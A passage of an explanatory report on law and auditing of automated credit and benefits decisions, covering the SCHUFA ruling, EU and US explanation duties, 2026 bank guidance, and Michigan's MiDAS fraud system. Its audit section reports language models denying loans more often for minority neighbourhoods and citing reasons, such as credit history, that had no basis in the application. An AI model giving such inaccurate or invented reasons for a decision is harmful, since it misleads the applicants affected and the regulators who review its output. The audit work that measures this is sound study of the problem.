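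These rights apply only to automated decisions, and a credit agency can say that it only supplies a score. In the case that led to the CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

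The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's application when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the credit agency would not owe the customer an explanation, and the bank generally could not give one because it did not have the information. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had been decisive in this case and whether one of the GDPR's exceptions allowed the automated decision.

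The same reasoning would apply to a company that feeds loan files to a language model and sells the resulting recommendations. If lenders almost always follow them, the company is making decisions under Article 22 and owes the explanation. The reasoning might also apply within a single organisation where staff accept nearly every recommendation, but the SCHUFA case involved separate companies, and the court did not decide that point.

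### What different data would have changed

A lender using the invented scorecard from the American example can meet the standard suggested in the Austrian case. The applicant scored 115 against a cutoff of 150, so the lender can work out which changes would have given the applicant the missing 35 points.

| Change to the applicant's data | New total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible record on delinquencies | 160 | Approved |
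| Best possible card utilisation | 155 | Approved |
| Best possible length of history and recent inquiries together | 140 | Refused |

The lender could tell the applicant that late payments or high card use made the difference, and that a longer history and fewer inquiries would not have been enough. With the table of intervals, it could also say how far card use would have needed to fall. These statements are exact, and an authority can check them.

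Telling applicants how changes in their data would have changed the result may still not be a complete explanation. The CJEU said only that the national court "could" find this information sufficient, and it separately required that people be able to understand which of their data the system used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how the system used that data, though the release is not binding. A company can also choose which changes to mention. If the applicant's sex and income both affected a score, a statement about income alone would be true but would omit the factor the applicant had most reason to contest.

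A lender using a language model can produce the same kind of statement by changing the file and rerunning the model. It can also ask the model what would have changed the decision and then test the answer. But for several reasons, the resulting statement is less reliable than the scorecard's.

A language model may answer differently on identical input. Suppose it approves the original file in 2 of 20 runs, and in 17 of 20 once the lender removes the late payments. The late payments clearly mattered, but 17 approvals in 20 runs are compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval). The lender can honestly tell the applicant only that they would probably have got the loan without the late payments.

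Finding a threshold is harder. To learn what income would have been enough, a lender might test values between 1,500 and 3,000 in steps of 50. Repeatedly halving the range would take about five tests, or 100 runs at 20 runs per test. But halving works only if a model that approves the application at one income also approves it at every higher income. Developers can build that condition into a scorecard, but nothing guarantees it in a language model, so the lender would have to test all 30 values, which takes 600 runs. That is feasible for one complaint, but the lender might still find uneven approval rates across incomes instead of a threshold.

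The altered file must also be consistent. If the lender deletes the late payments from the credit record but leaves in a letter apologising for them, it has tested a contradictory application. The lender also needs to run the test on the version of the model that made the original decision, which the vendor may have withdrawn.

A lender that tested only late payments and income would also miss an influence like the sentence about religion in the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues. Its statement to the customer would still be accurate, but incomplete. Reruns can therefore support a true statement about a particular fact, provided the lender phrases it as a probability. They do not establish the full procedure and principles that the model applied, and the lender has no written rule it could use to explain the rest.

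### Logging, oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for systems with the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes two of these uses: evaluating people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and deciding for public authorities who is eligible for essential benefits, including whether to reduce or reclaim them. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* adds risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. That entry does not mention claims, so it does not cover a private insurer's model that decides whether to pay a medical bill. Draft European Commission guidelines count telecommunications as an essential service but not premium credit cards, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), so a credit check like CK's could qualify.

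It is less clear whether the act covers rule engines. Its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people, but the 2026 amendments list expert systems among the types of AI. The GDPR, by contrast, covers a fully automated refusal whatever technology produced it.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems to record events automatically. Organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, though the logs need not show why a model refused someone. The act also requires human oversight by people with the training and authority to do the job. They must understand the system's limits and their own tendency to over-rely on it, and be able to override its output or stop the system.

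Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision based on a high-risk system's output adversely affects them. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an employee made the final decision. This matters when a language model only recommends an outcome, because the GDPR right to an explanation may not apply if a person genuinely made the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, so it fills gaps in the GDPR rather than requiring a second explanation.

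Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the logging and oversight duties for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not postpone, so on paper the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. But the timetable does postpone the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 covers no systems before December 2027.

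The act will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that companies may also keep selling units of a model that was lawfully on the market before the deadline, as long as its design stays the same. A bank that replaces its scorecard with a language model in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would bind a bank making the same change a month later. Vendors replace language models often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend on whether such an update counts as a significant design change.

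*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* points to Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can demand a clear explanation of its logic, give their own view and ask for a review. The processing need not be fully automated, so a lender cannot avoid the duty by having an employee sign off on the result.

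### More and less than American notice law

European law requires a fuller explanation than Regulation B does. An American notice that gives only "length of residence" as the reason would hardly meet the European requirement to explain the procedure and principles applied. European customers can also contest a fully automated decision before a human, and their rights cover benefits and phone contracts as well as loans.

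American law requires more in other respects. A lender must send its notice without being asked, though the notice may just offer the reasons on request. The GDPR explanation is due only after a request, normally within a month. CK was still waiting for hers more than five years after winning a final judgment. Regulation B also covers refusals by human underwriters and has no trade-secret exception to the duty to give reasons. It requires lenders to keep records for 25 months, compared with the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs.

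A lender using a language model may find the American duty to give every principal reason harder to meet than the European duty to explain a refusal. If European courts accept a statement of how different data would have changed the result, the lender can test that statement before sending it.

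## Checking a lending model: a mortgage audit and the 2026 bank guidance

Some faults in a lending model are visible only across many applicants, and a refusal letter concerns just one. A person whom the model would have approved in a different neighbourhood cannot learn that from their letter, even if the letter is accurate. The bank can detect this through validation, in which people independent of the developers test whether a model is sound and performs as intended. In April 2026 American bank regulators replaced their fifteen-year-old guidance on validation and left language models out of the new version. In July a change to Regulation B removed one of the main legal reasons for testing whether a lending model disadvantages particular groups.

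### The same applicant in two neighbourhoods

American lenders report their mortgage decisions under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act and choose from nine standard codes to explain each refusal. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used these reports to test four open language models as underwriters. The test used home-purchase applications from 2023 that lenders in five states had refused. Each came from a census tract, a small statistical area, where at least half the residents were Black, at least half were Hispanic, or at least 30 percent were Asian.

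For each application, the researchers looked for a tract in the same metropolitan area that was at least 70 percent White and had a similar income level. They made a copy of the application that kept the applicant's finances but used the other tract's figures for relative income and minority share of the population. This gave them 8,373 pairs. Each of four models judged both versions under each of four prompts, for 267,936 evaluations in total.

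The prompt contained the applicant's income, the loan amount, the debt-to-income ratio, the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value), the purpose and type of loan, and the two neighbourhood figures. The model had to approve or deny the application and select reasons for any denial from the nine codes. The researchers set the temperature to zero so that the same prompt always produced the same output.

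Suppose a model denies only the minority-tract version in b of n pairs and only the White-tract version in c pairs. The gap in denial rates is then (b − c) / n. The audit, like the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, tested whether decisions changed more often in one direction than the other. McNemar's test does this with the quantity (b − c)² / (b + c), which is large when chance is an unlikely explanation.

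The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B on 373 pairs from Hispanic tracts in New York. The model denied 54.7 percent of the Hispanic-tract versions and 34.0 percent of the White-tract versions, a difference of 77 denials.

The researchers tested the plain prompt and three versions with an added instruction: to be fair and comply with ECOA, to ignore neighbourhood data, or to act as a fair-lending examiner. The table gives the average gap over 15 comparisons, one for each of the three groups in each state.

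| Model | Significant gaps, plain prompt | Average gap, plain prompt | Told to be fair | Told to ignore neighbourhood | Cast as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 15 | 12.0 points | 10.3 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 13 of 15 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 of 15 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 of 15 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

No instruction helped all four models. The instruction to ignore the neighbourhood more than halved the gap for Llama-3.1-8B but made little difference for Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of the same model with extra training on financial material. The examiner role widened the gap for three of the four models.

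### Reasons that changed with the neighbourhood

The researchers also compared the stated reasons in pairs where the model denied both versions. Approval rates alone would not have revealed the differences in Mistral-7B's reasons. It denied 20.9 percent of New York applications from Hispanic tracts in each version, but gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority-tract version and 2.56 for the White-tract version. It chose "other" in 51.3 percent of the minority-tract denials and 7.7 percent of the White-tract denials. These percentages come from at most 78 pairs, but the imbalance in "other" was significant in 11 of Mistral's 15 comparisons. A borrower denied for "other" has no specific reason to dispute, such as a miscalculated debt-to-income ratio. Agarwal and colleagues point out that using "other" also comes close to breaching Regulation B's requirement to give specific reasons.

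Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral, the property that secures the loan, in 39.7 percent of its denials for Hispanic tracts in New York and 25.4 percent of its denials for comparable White tracts. The loan-to-value ratio was the same in both versions. The tracts were also matched on income, so the model was mostly responding to the minority share, although a neighbourhood may also affect what a house will sell for.

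Some reasons had no basis in the application. The prompt contained no information about credit history, yet credit history appeared as a reason in 52.6 percent of Llama-Open-Finance-8B's denials for Black tracts in Georgia and 45.9 percent for the matched White tracts. The gap raises a fairness problem, but even at the lower rate, a lender that copied this reason into a denial notice would be naming a factor it never considered.

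Qwen2.5-7B often used the denial code "incomplete application", which is arguably accurate for a file without a credit score. The Black-tract and White-tract versions of the file were equally incomplete, yet in Illinois the model used that code for 78.1 percent of Black-tract denials and 66.7 percent of White-tract denials.

The researchers compared the models with the original lenders using Jaccard similarity, the number of codes two lists share divided by the number of distinct codes across both. If a lender cited debt-to-income ratio and credit history, and a model cited debt-to-income ratio, collateral and insufficient cash, they share one of four codes, for a similarity of 0.25. The averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. A poor match was likely anyway, because the lenders had seen credit files that the models had not. Qwen2.5-7B also cited an average of 4.5 to 6 codes per denial, which lowers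 its score even when the lender's reason is among them.

Comparing the two versions is more informative, because both describe the same applicant and the lender's codes are the same. With the plain prompt, three models matched the lender slightly less well on the minority-tract version, by 0.008 to 0.023 on average, so most of the reasons they added for minority neighbourhoods were not ones the lender had given. The models may have learned general associations from their training text, but they were not reproducing the lender's underwriting.

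The added instructions also changed the reasons the models gave for denials. With the plain prompt, "other" was significantly more common for minority tracts in 20 of 60 comparisons across the four models. Adding a general request for fairness raised that number to 35, and casting the models as examiners raised it to 29. Telling them to ignore the neighbourhood lowered it to 15. With the request for fairness, Qwen2.5-7B gave applicants from Black tracts in Illinois fewer reasons than their White-tract counterparts, but it cited "other" in 68.1 percent of their denials, compared with 41.7 percent for the White-tract applicants. The instruction to ignore the neighbourhood led Llama-3.1-8B to cite credit history more often for minority tracts in 10 of 15 comparisons, though it had shown no such imbalance before.

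### How far the findings reach

The models have 7 to 8 billion parameters (learned numbers), so they are far smaller than the systems a large bank would probably choose. The researchers also used one chat format for every prompt instead of the format each model was trained on. This can change how closely a model follows the general instructions at the start, which contained the fairness wording, so the results for those instructions are the least reliable.

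Real lenders had refused every applicant in the sample, so the audit does not show how the models would treat people lenders approved, who make up most mortgage applicants. It also cannot show which of the models' approvals were mistakes, because nobody knows whether these applicants would have repaid.

The researchers describe the minority share as a proxy for race, but a line labelled "tract minority population" is close to an open statement about race. A careful lender would leave it out, which might do more than any of the added instructions. A language model could still infer much the same thing from an address, though the audit did not measure how strongly a model would react to one. The missing credit scores and savings may also have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood figures than they would with a full application.

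Tests of larger models differ in design and results. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Bowen and others found racial disparities in a 2024 study that gave GPT-4 Turbo 6,000 applications based on 1,000 real records, stating the applicant's race and varying the credit score. Cook and Kazinnik also stated race, and found in 2025 that language models produced larger differences than those seen historically. But in the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues on hidden influences, Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B approved minority applicants slightly more often. The direction of the effect depends on the model and the set-up, so a bank cannot rely on someone else's audit of a different model.

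It also cannot assume that past human decisions were unbiased. In 2023, lenders refused 16.6 percent of Black applicants and 5.8 percent of non-Hispanic White applicants for conventional home-purchase loans secured by a first mortgage. An analysis of lenders' reports from 2018 to 2021, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that lenders gave "other" as the reason for refusal more often for applicants of color than for comparable White applicants.

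### Validating a scorecard and a rented language model

*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Validators need enough expertise and independence to challenge the developers, and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. Validation generally comes before a model's first use.

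With a scorecard, validators can start from the development file. They can ask which past loans the developers used, how they defined a default and why late payments lower the score by as much as they do. They can also re-estimate the points, then test the scorecard on loans the developers held back, including loans from a later period.

Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what borrowers did. Suppose a scorecard predicts that 4 percent of borrowers with scores between 150 and 159 will default. On 1,000 such loans, the bank expects 40 defaults but sees 62. Chance alone would typically move the number by about 6, the square root of 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96. The excess of 22 is about three and a half times that, so the scorecard probably underestimates risk in this range and needs recalibration. Monitoring repeats such comparisons while the scorecard is in use, because the economy and the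 mix of applicants change.

Some of this carries over to a language model that a bank rents from a vendor.

| Step | Scorecard | Rented language model |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the design | Validators can read every factor and re-estimate the points | Validators can read the prompt, but usually not the training data, and the weights contain no readable lending rule |
| Test on loans from a later period | The developers can keep these loans out of the data | The training text may describe what happened in that period |
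| Compare predictions with repayment | Each score corresponds to an expected default rate | The bank has to obtain a probability from the model, or judge its yes-or-no answers |
| Monitor in use | Applicants and the economy may change | The vendor may also change the model |
| Change one fact and rerun | The effect follows from the points | The test works, but may need many runs |

Replacing a rule engine with a language model weakens the review of the model's design more than any other check. The agencies accept that a model's theory cannot always be checked directly, and suggest using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others instead. A bank could run the language model alongside its existing scorecard and study the applications on which they disagree, though this would not explain why they disagree.

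Testing on old loans can also overstate how well a language model will do on new ones. A scorecard built in 2019 contains no information about the pandemic when a bank tests it on loans from 2021. The training data of a language model from 2025 may include thousands of articles about which industries laid people off. The model could do well on the 2021 loans because of that hindsight, and then do worse on next year's applications.

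Agarwal and colleagues used the changed-fact test in the last row. They ran all their evaluations on a single graphics processor, so a bank can afford the test.

An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, goes further and calls traditional validation of such tools before deployment "nearly impossible", because vendors update models continuously and staff find new uses for them. This is too sweeping for a lending decision, because a bank can restrict a model to one task and keep a fixed copy of an open model on its own computers, as the audit's researchers did. The argument is stronger for a rented model that the vendor can change, because the test results may come from a version no longer in use.

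### What the April 2026 guidance covers

The agencies published their revised guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2, which replaces the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

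The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind its design or use. A footnote also excludes agentic AI and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving".

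The 2026 guidance excludes rule-based software, such as a rule engine that checks whether an applicant is over 18 and has an income above a fixed amount. The guidance doesn't mention scorecards by name, but this exclusion does not apply to them. Although using a scorecard requires only addition, its designers derived the points statistically. A bank with a very simple scorecard might still argue that it is not "complex", a word the 2011 definition did not include.

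Even for models within its scope, the new guidance is less demanding than the 2011 guidance it replaced. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the main differences. The 2011 text called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the new one sets no interval. Banks previously had to obtain evidence from vendors of how their models were developed, and keep contingency plans in case a vendor failed them. The new guidance describes it as sound practice to understand a vendor's model and monitor its results. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

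The guidance excludes both rule engines and language models, so it does not call for a bank to validate either when it replaces one with the other. The lack of validation mattered less for the rules, because staff could read them.

When a bank replaces a scorecard with a language model, the guidance stops applying. Independent validators then have no agreed description of what to examine, although the new model is harder to examine. If the bank keeps the scorecard and adds a language model to review borderline cases, the guidance covers only the scorecard, even when the language model produces the refusal.

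Less oversight is lost if a language model only reads payslips and bank statements and passes figures to the scorecard. The guidance still covers the scorecard, and the agencies' description of model testing includes the quality and relevance of the inputs. A validator therefore has grounds to ask how often the language model misreads an income.

### Whether general duties fill the gap

Supporters of the exclusion reply that it does not exempt language models from oversight. In the same footnote, the agencies wrote that a bank's own risk-management and governance practices should determine the controls on tools outside the guidance. Sullivan & Cromwell take this to mean that language models remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks generally. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision,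 took a similar view of other risk-management practices in May. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy many mortgage lenders' loans, also now require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems.

There was also a case for change, because SR 11-7 suited statistical models with stable behaviour. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion article, applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance. But the article locates the risk in removing a poorly fitting framework without replacing it, rather than in the removal itself.

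That distinction is the main weakness in the supporters' reply. General duties let regulators act after something goes wrong, but they don't require an independent test of a lending model before the bank uses it. They also focus on the bank's own losses. A model that turns away a few hundred reliable borrowers from minority neighbourhoods may cost a large bank too little for its risk managers to notice.

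The agencies promised to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future". Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) still described the request as planned in May, and there was no clear sign of it by early December. Meanwhile, AI had become a topic in routine bank examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

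The OCC went further on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework explicitly includes credit decisions and suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm. It advises examiners to consider how much authority a bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can move money may therefore present more risk than a sophisticated model that drafts internal documents. Under this approach, a language model that refuses loans without human review would deserve close attention.

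*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the framework treats some principles of model risk management as useful for generative AI too. Banks may adapt how often and how independently they check a model whose answers vary or that a vendor keeps updating. This partly restores what the April footnote removed, but only as something for examiners to consider, since the framework sets no requirements for banks.

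Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says the framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The framework does warn that AI's opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, according to Morrison Foerster. Morrison Foerster also says the framework leaves the bank's legal obligations unchanged, but one of those obligations had just become narrower.

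### Testing for unequal effects after July 2026

Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that harms one group more than others. Regulation B had recognised both since 1977. Under its "effects test", a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful even without intent to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice could not reasonably meet as well.

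The audit shows how this test might apply to a language model. The minority-tract versions fared worse, so the lender would have to show a business need for the neighbourhood figures. It would then have to consider alternatives, such as removing the minority share from the prompt or choosing another model. Mistral-7B would look like a good alternative based on its denial rates, but less so based on its reasons.

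On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July, that removes the effects test and states that ECOA does not provide for it. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the agency's argument. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the housing and age-discrimination laws because those laws contain phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect". ECOA only prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, which the CFPB reads as requiring intent. The CFPB also argues that the legislative history behind the 1977 test cannot override the text.

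The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, opposes the rule in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). It argues that the Supreme Court was interpreting the same "on the basis of" wording in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established the effects test. Congressional reports on ECOA expressly referred to that case, and Congress has amended the act several times without rejecting the test. Federal agencies jointly endorsed the test in 1994.

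The dispute is over which words the Supreme Court's earlier decisions depended on, and the lower courts have not settled it. According to Husch Blackwell, one federal appeals court has assumed that disparate-impact claims are possible under ECOA. Another noted that the act lacks the language about adverse effects but declined to decide whether such claims are possible. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so they could allow these claims despite the rule.

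Two lawsuits ask courts to strike down the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers followed on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The Washington plaintiffs also object to the comment period of only 32 days and to the CFPB's handling of more than 60,000 comments. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds.

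Mortgage lenders still have a strong legal reason to test their models. Under a 2015 Supreme Court decision, the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, so a lender using one of the audited models would still be exposed to them. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but the repeal cannot undo the court's decision. States such as California, New York and Massachusetts also allow disparate-impact claims, including for some other types of credit. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending, according to Smith (2026) in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

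Federal enforcement is moving in the opposite direction. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The mortgage industry is also challenging state rules. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, describes the industry's argument that such rules push lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. The argument is strong if a lender can close a gap only by adjusting scores for different groups. It is weaker if deleting a line about the neighbourhood from the prompt is enough, because the lender then treats every application the same way.

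The change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans in states without an effects test of their own. The new Regulation B still forbids neutral criteria that act as proxies for race if the lender designed or applied them with intent to disadvantage a group. That intent is harder to prove with a rented language model than with a scorecard. A scorecard's development file may show who chose a factor and why, but nobody at the bank chose the language model's association between a neighbourhood and a refusal. The CFPB has indicated that lenders may keep monitoring outcomes by group, and Husch Blackwell advises them to do so. But a lender that finds a gap and keeps using the model has created evidence that it knew, which it would have avoided by not testing.

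## Benefits rule engines that failed: Michigan and Arkansas

Michigan's unemployment agency used a rule engine from October 2013 to August 2015 to find benefit claimants guilty of fraud, and later reversed most of the findings. In 2016 Arkansas began using a formula to set hours of home care for disabled people, until a judge ordered it to stop. Officials could have read and tested both systems' rules before using them. Readable rules did not protect claimants, but they helped lawyers and auditors a great deal once somebody challenged the results.

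### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan called its software the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. FAST Enterprises, a software company, built it, and CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, advised the agency and managed the project. Five claimants later sued both companies and several officials. The most detailed account of the rules is in the *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan issued in that case in December 2020.

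Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment caused by an intentional misrepresentation, and MiDAS inferred both. To find overpayments, it compared claimants' benefits with the wages their employers reported for each quarter. If an employer did not break the wages down by week, the software divided the total equally among the quarter's 13 weeks. For example, a worker might earn $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lose the job and truthfully claim benefits for the other nine. MiDAS would assign the worker $400 in wages for every week, so all nine claims would look false.

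The software then sent a questionnaire. It asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question came with eight possible answers. MiDAS followed this rule:

intentional fraud if there is no reply by the deadline, or the answer is 1, 6 or 7

Answer 1 ("I needed the money") and answers 6 and 7 (someone else had reported or filed for the claimant) each led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant had answered "no" to the first question. Claimants had 10 days to respond if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used the post. Most of the intentional-fraud cases that the US Department of Labor examined came from missed deadlines.

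The results could look odd to anyone who read them. In one case, the agency found that Khadija Cole had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. It demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount. Cole later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, but the identical figures still suggest that nobody had checked what she earned in any particular week.

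### Notices that left out the deciding rule

Claimants who had chosen electronic correspondence got a generic email that asked them to check their online account and did not mention fraud. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so many recipients had stopped drawing benefits and had little reason to log in. When letters came back as undeliverable, the agency did not update the system, and MiDAS kept sending mail to the same addresses.

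After finding fraud, the software issued two notices with the same title and form number. The first gave the reason for the supposed overpayment, for example that the claimant had quit a job voluntarily. The second said the claimant's "actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information", but not why the agency thought so. A person found to have committed fraud because they missed a deadline could read both notices without learning that this was the reason.

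A separate list set out the debt. The penalty was twice the overpayment if the overpayment was under $500 and four times if it was $500 or more, with interest of 1 percent a month. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then triggered the interception of the claimant's tax refunds. The agency could also garnish the claimant's wages.

The agency sent Michelle Davison's questionnaire to an address where she had probably stopped living. In December 2014 she phoned the agency and gave it the address of a homeless shelter, but it did not send the questionnaire again. In mid-January 2015 it found her guilty of fraud. She testified that she first heard of the finding when the tax authorities intercepted her refund, though she admitted she did not check her mail consistently. She won a late appeal in 2017.

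### What due process requires

The US Constitution forbids states to take property without due process of law, and this protection covers benefits a person is entitled to. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments in New York, the Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they stop such payments, because an eligible person may have nothing to live on while waiting for an appeal. Officials must give timely notice with detailed reasons. At the hearing, the recipient may speak in person, present evidence, question opposing witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official must base the decision on the legal rules and the evidence presented, and state the reasons for it.

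*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) made the requirement more flexible. The Supreme Court held that the government could stop disability benefits before an oral hearing, and told courts to weigh three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far an additional safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

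The agency had told George Eldridge its reasons, and he could see his file and respond in writing. He could also have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won. The Court therefore relaxed the requirements for the hearing's timing and form, but still assumed that the person knew which reasons to answer.

The obvious safeguard for MiDAS was to get weekly wages from the employer before accusing anyone, though the agency later complained that employers often would not supply them. Without weekly figures, the agency was using MiDAS to accuse people of working in weeks when they might have had no job.

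The district court held in its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021) that the questionnaires and fraud notices fell far short of the required standard. According to the appeals court's ruling in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, the four remaining claimants had received notices and a right to appeal before the state took any money from them. *Goldberg* concerned the stopping of payments that people were still receiving, and no earlier case clearly forbade Michigan's procedure for recovering past payments. The appeals court therefore gave two supervisors immunity in 2023 without deciding whether the notices were constitutional.

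### Who had read the rules

Some people had read the rules and objected to them. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had "recommended against the fraud finding decision trees" and that his advice "went unheeded". But he had not reviewed whether spreading wages was legal. The manager whose team drafted the forms could not remember anyone discussing whether those forms gave claimants due process.

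CSG had recommended spreading wages when neither the employer nor the claimant provided usable figures. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered such findings too punitive. But the district court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* records that CSG wanted the software only to recommend decisions for examiners to review. CSG also wanted the questionnaire to state clearly that it concerned fraud. The agency instead introduced a questionnaire that gave fewer facts than the old one and did not warn that silence would lead to a fraud finding.

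Examiners did not reliably correct the errors, because they used the same decision trees. The agency's income from penalties might have prompted questions, since the fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency's director turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often.

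### Correcting the findings

The Department of Labor's November 2015 report found that MiDAS decided intent without a person assessing it, used estimated wages, offered claimants too few answers to choose from, did not clearly explain the grounds for suspicion and did not track undelivered emails. Under a 2017 settlement in another lawsuit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to review past findings. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) adds that the agency would obtain wage records that could be matched to particular weeks and delay collection while people appealed.

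The final results are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Original decision | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85 percent |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent |

These percentages imply that the agency reversed about 44,000 findings. Another 4,955 cases had already gone through appeals. The fraud cases from the period involved 49,910 people, some of whom had several cases. A widely quoted error rate of 93 percent comes from an earlier review, which reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

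The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS therefore erred most often on intent, which it had no real means of assessing.

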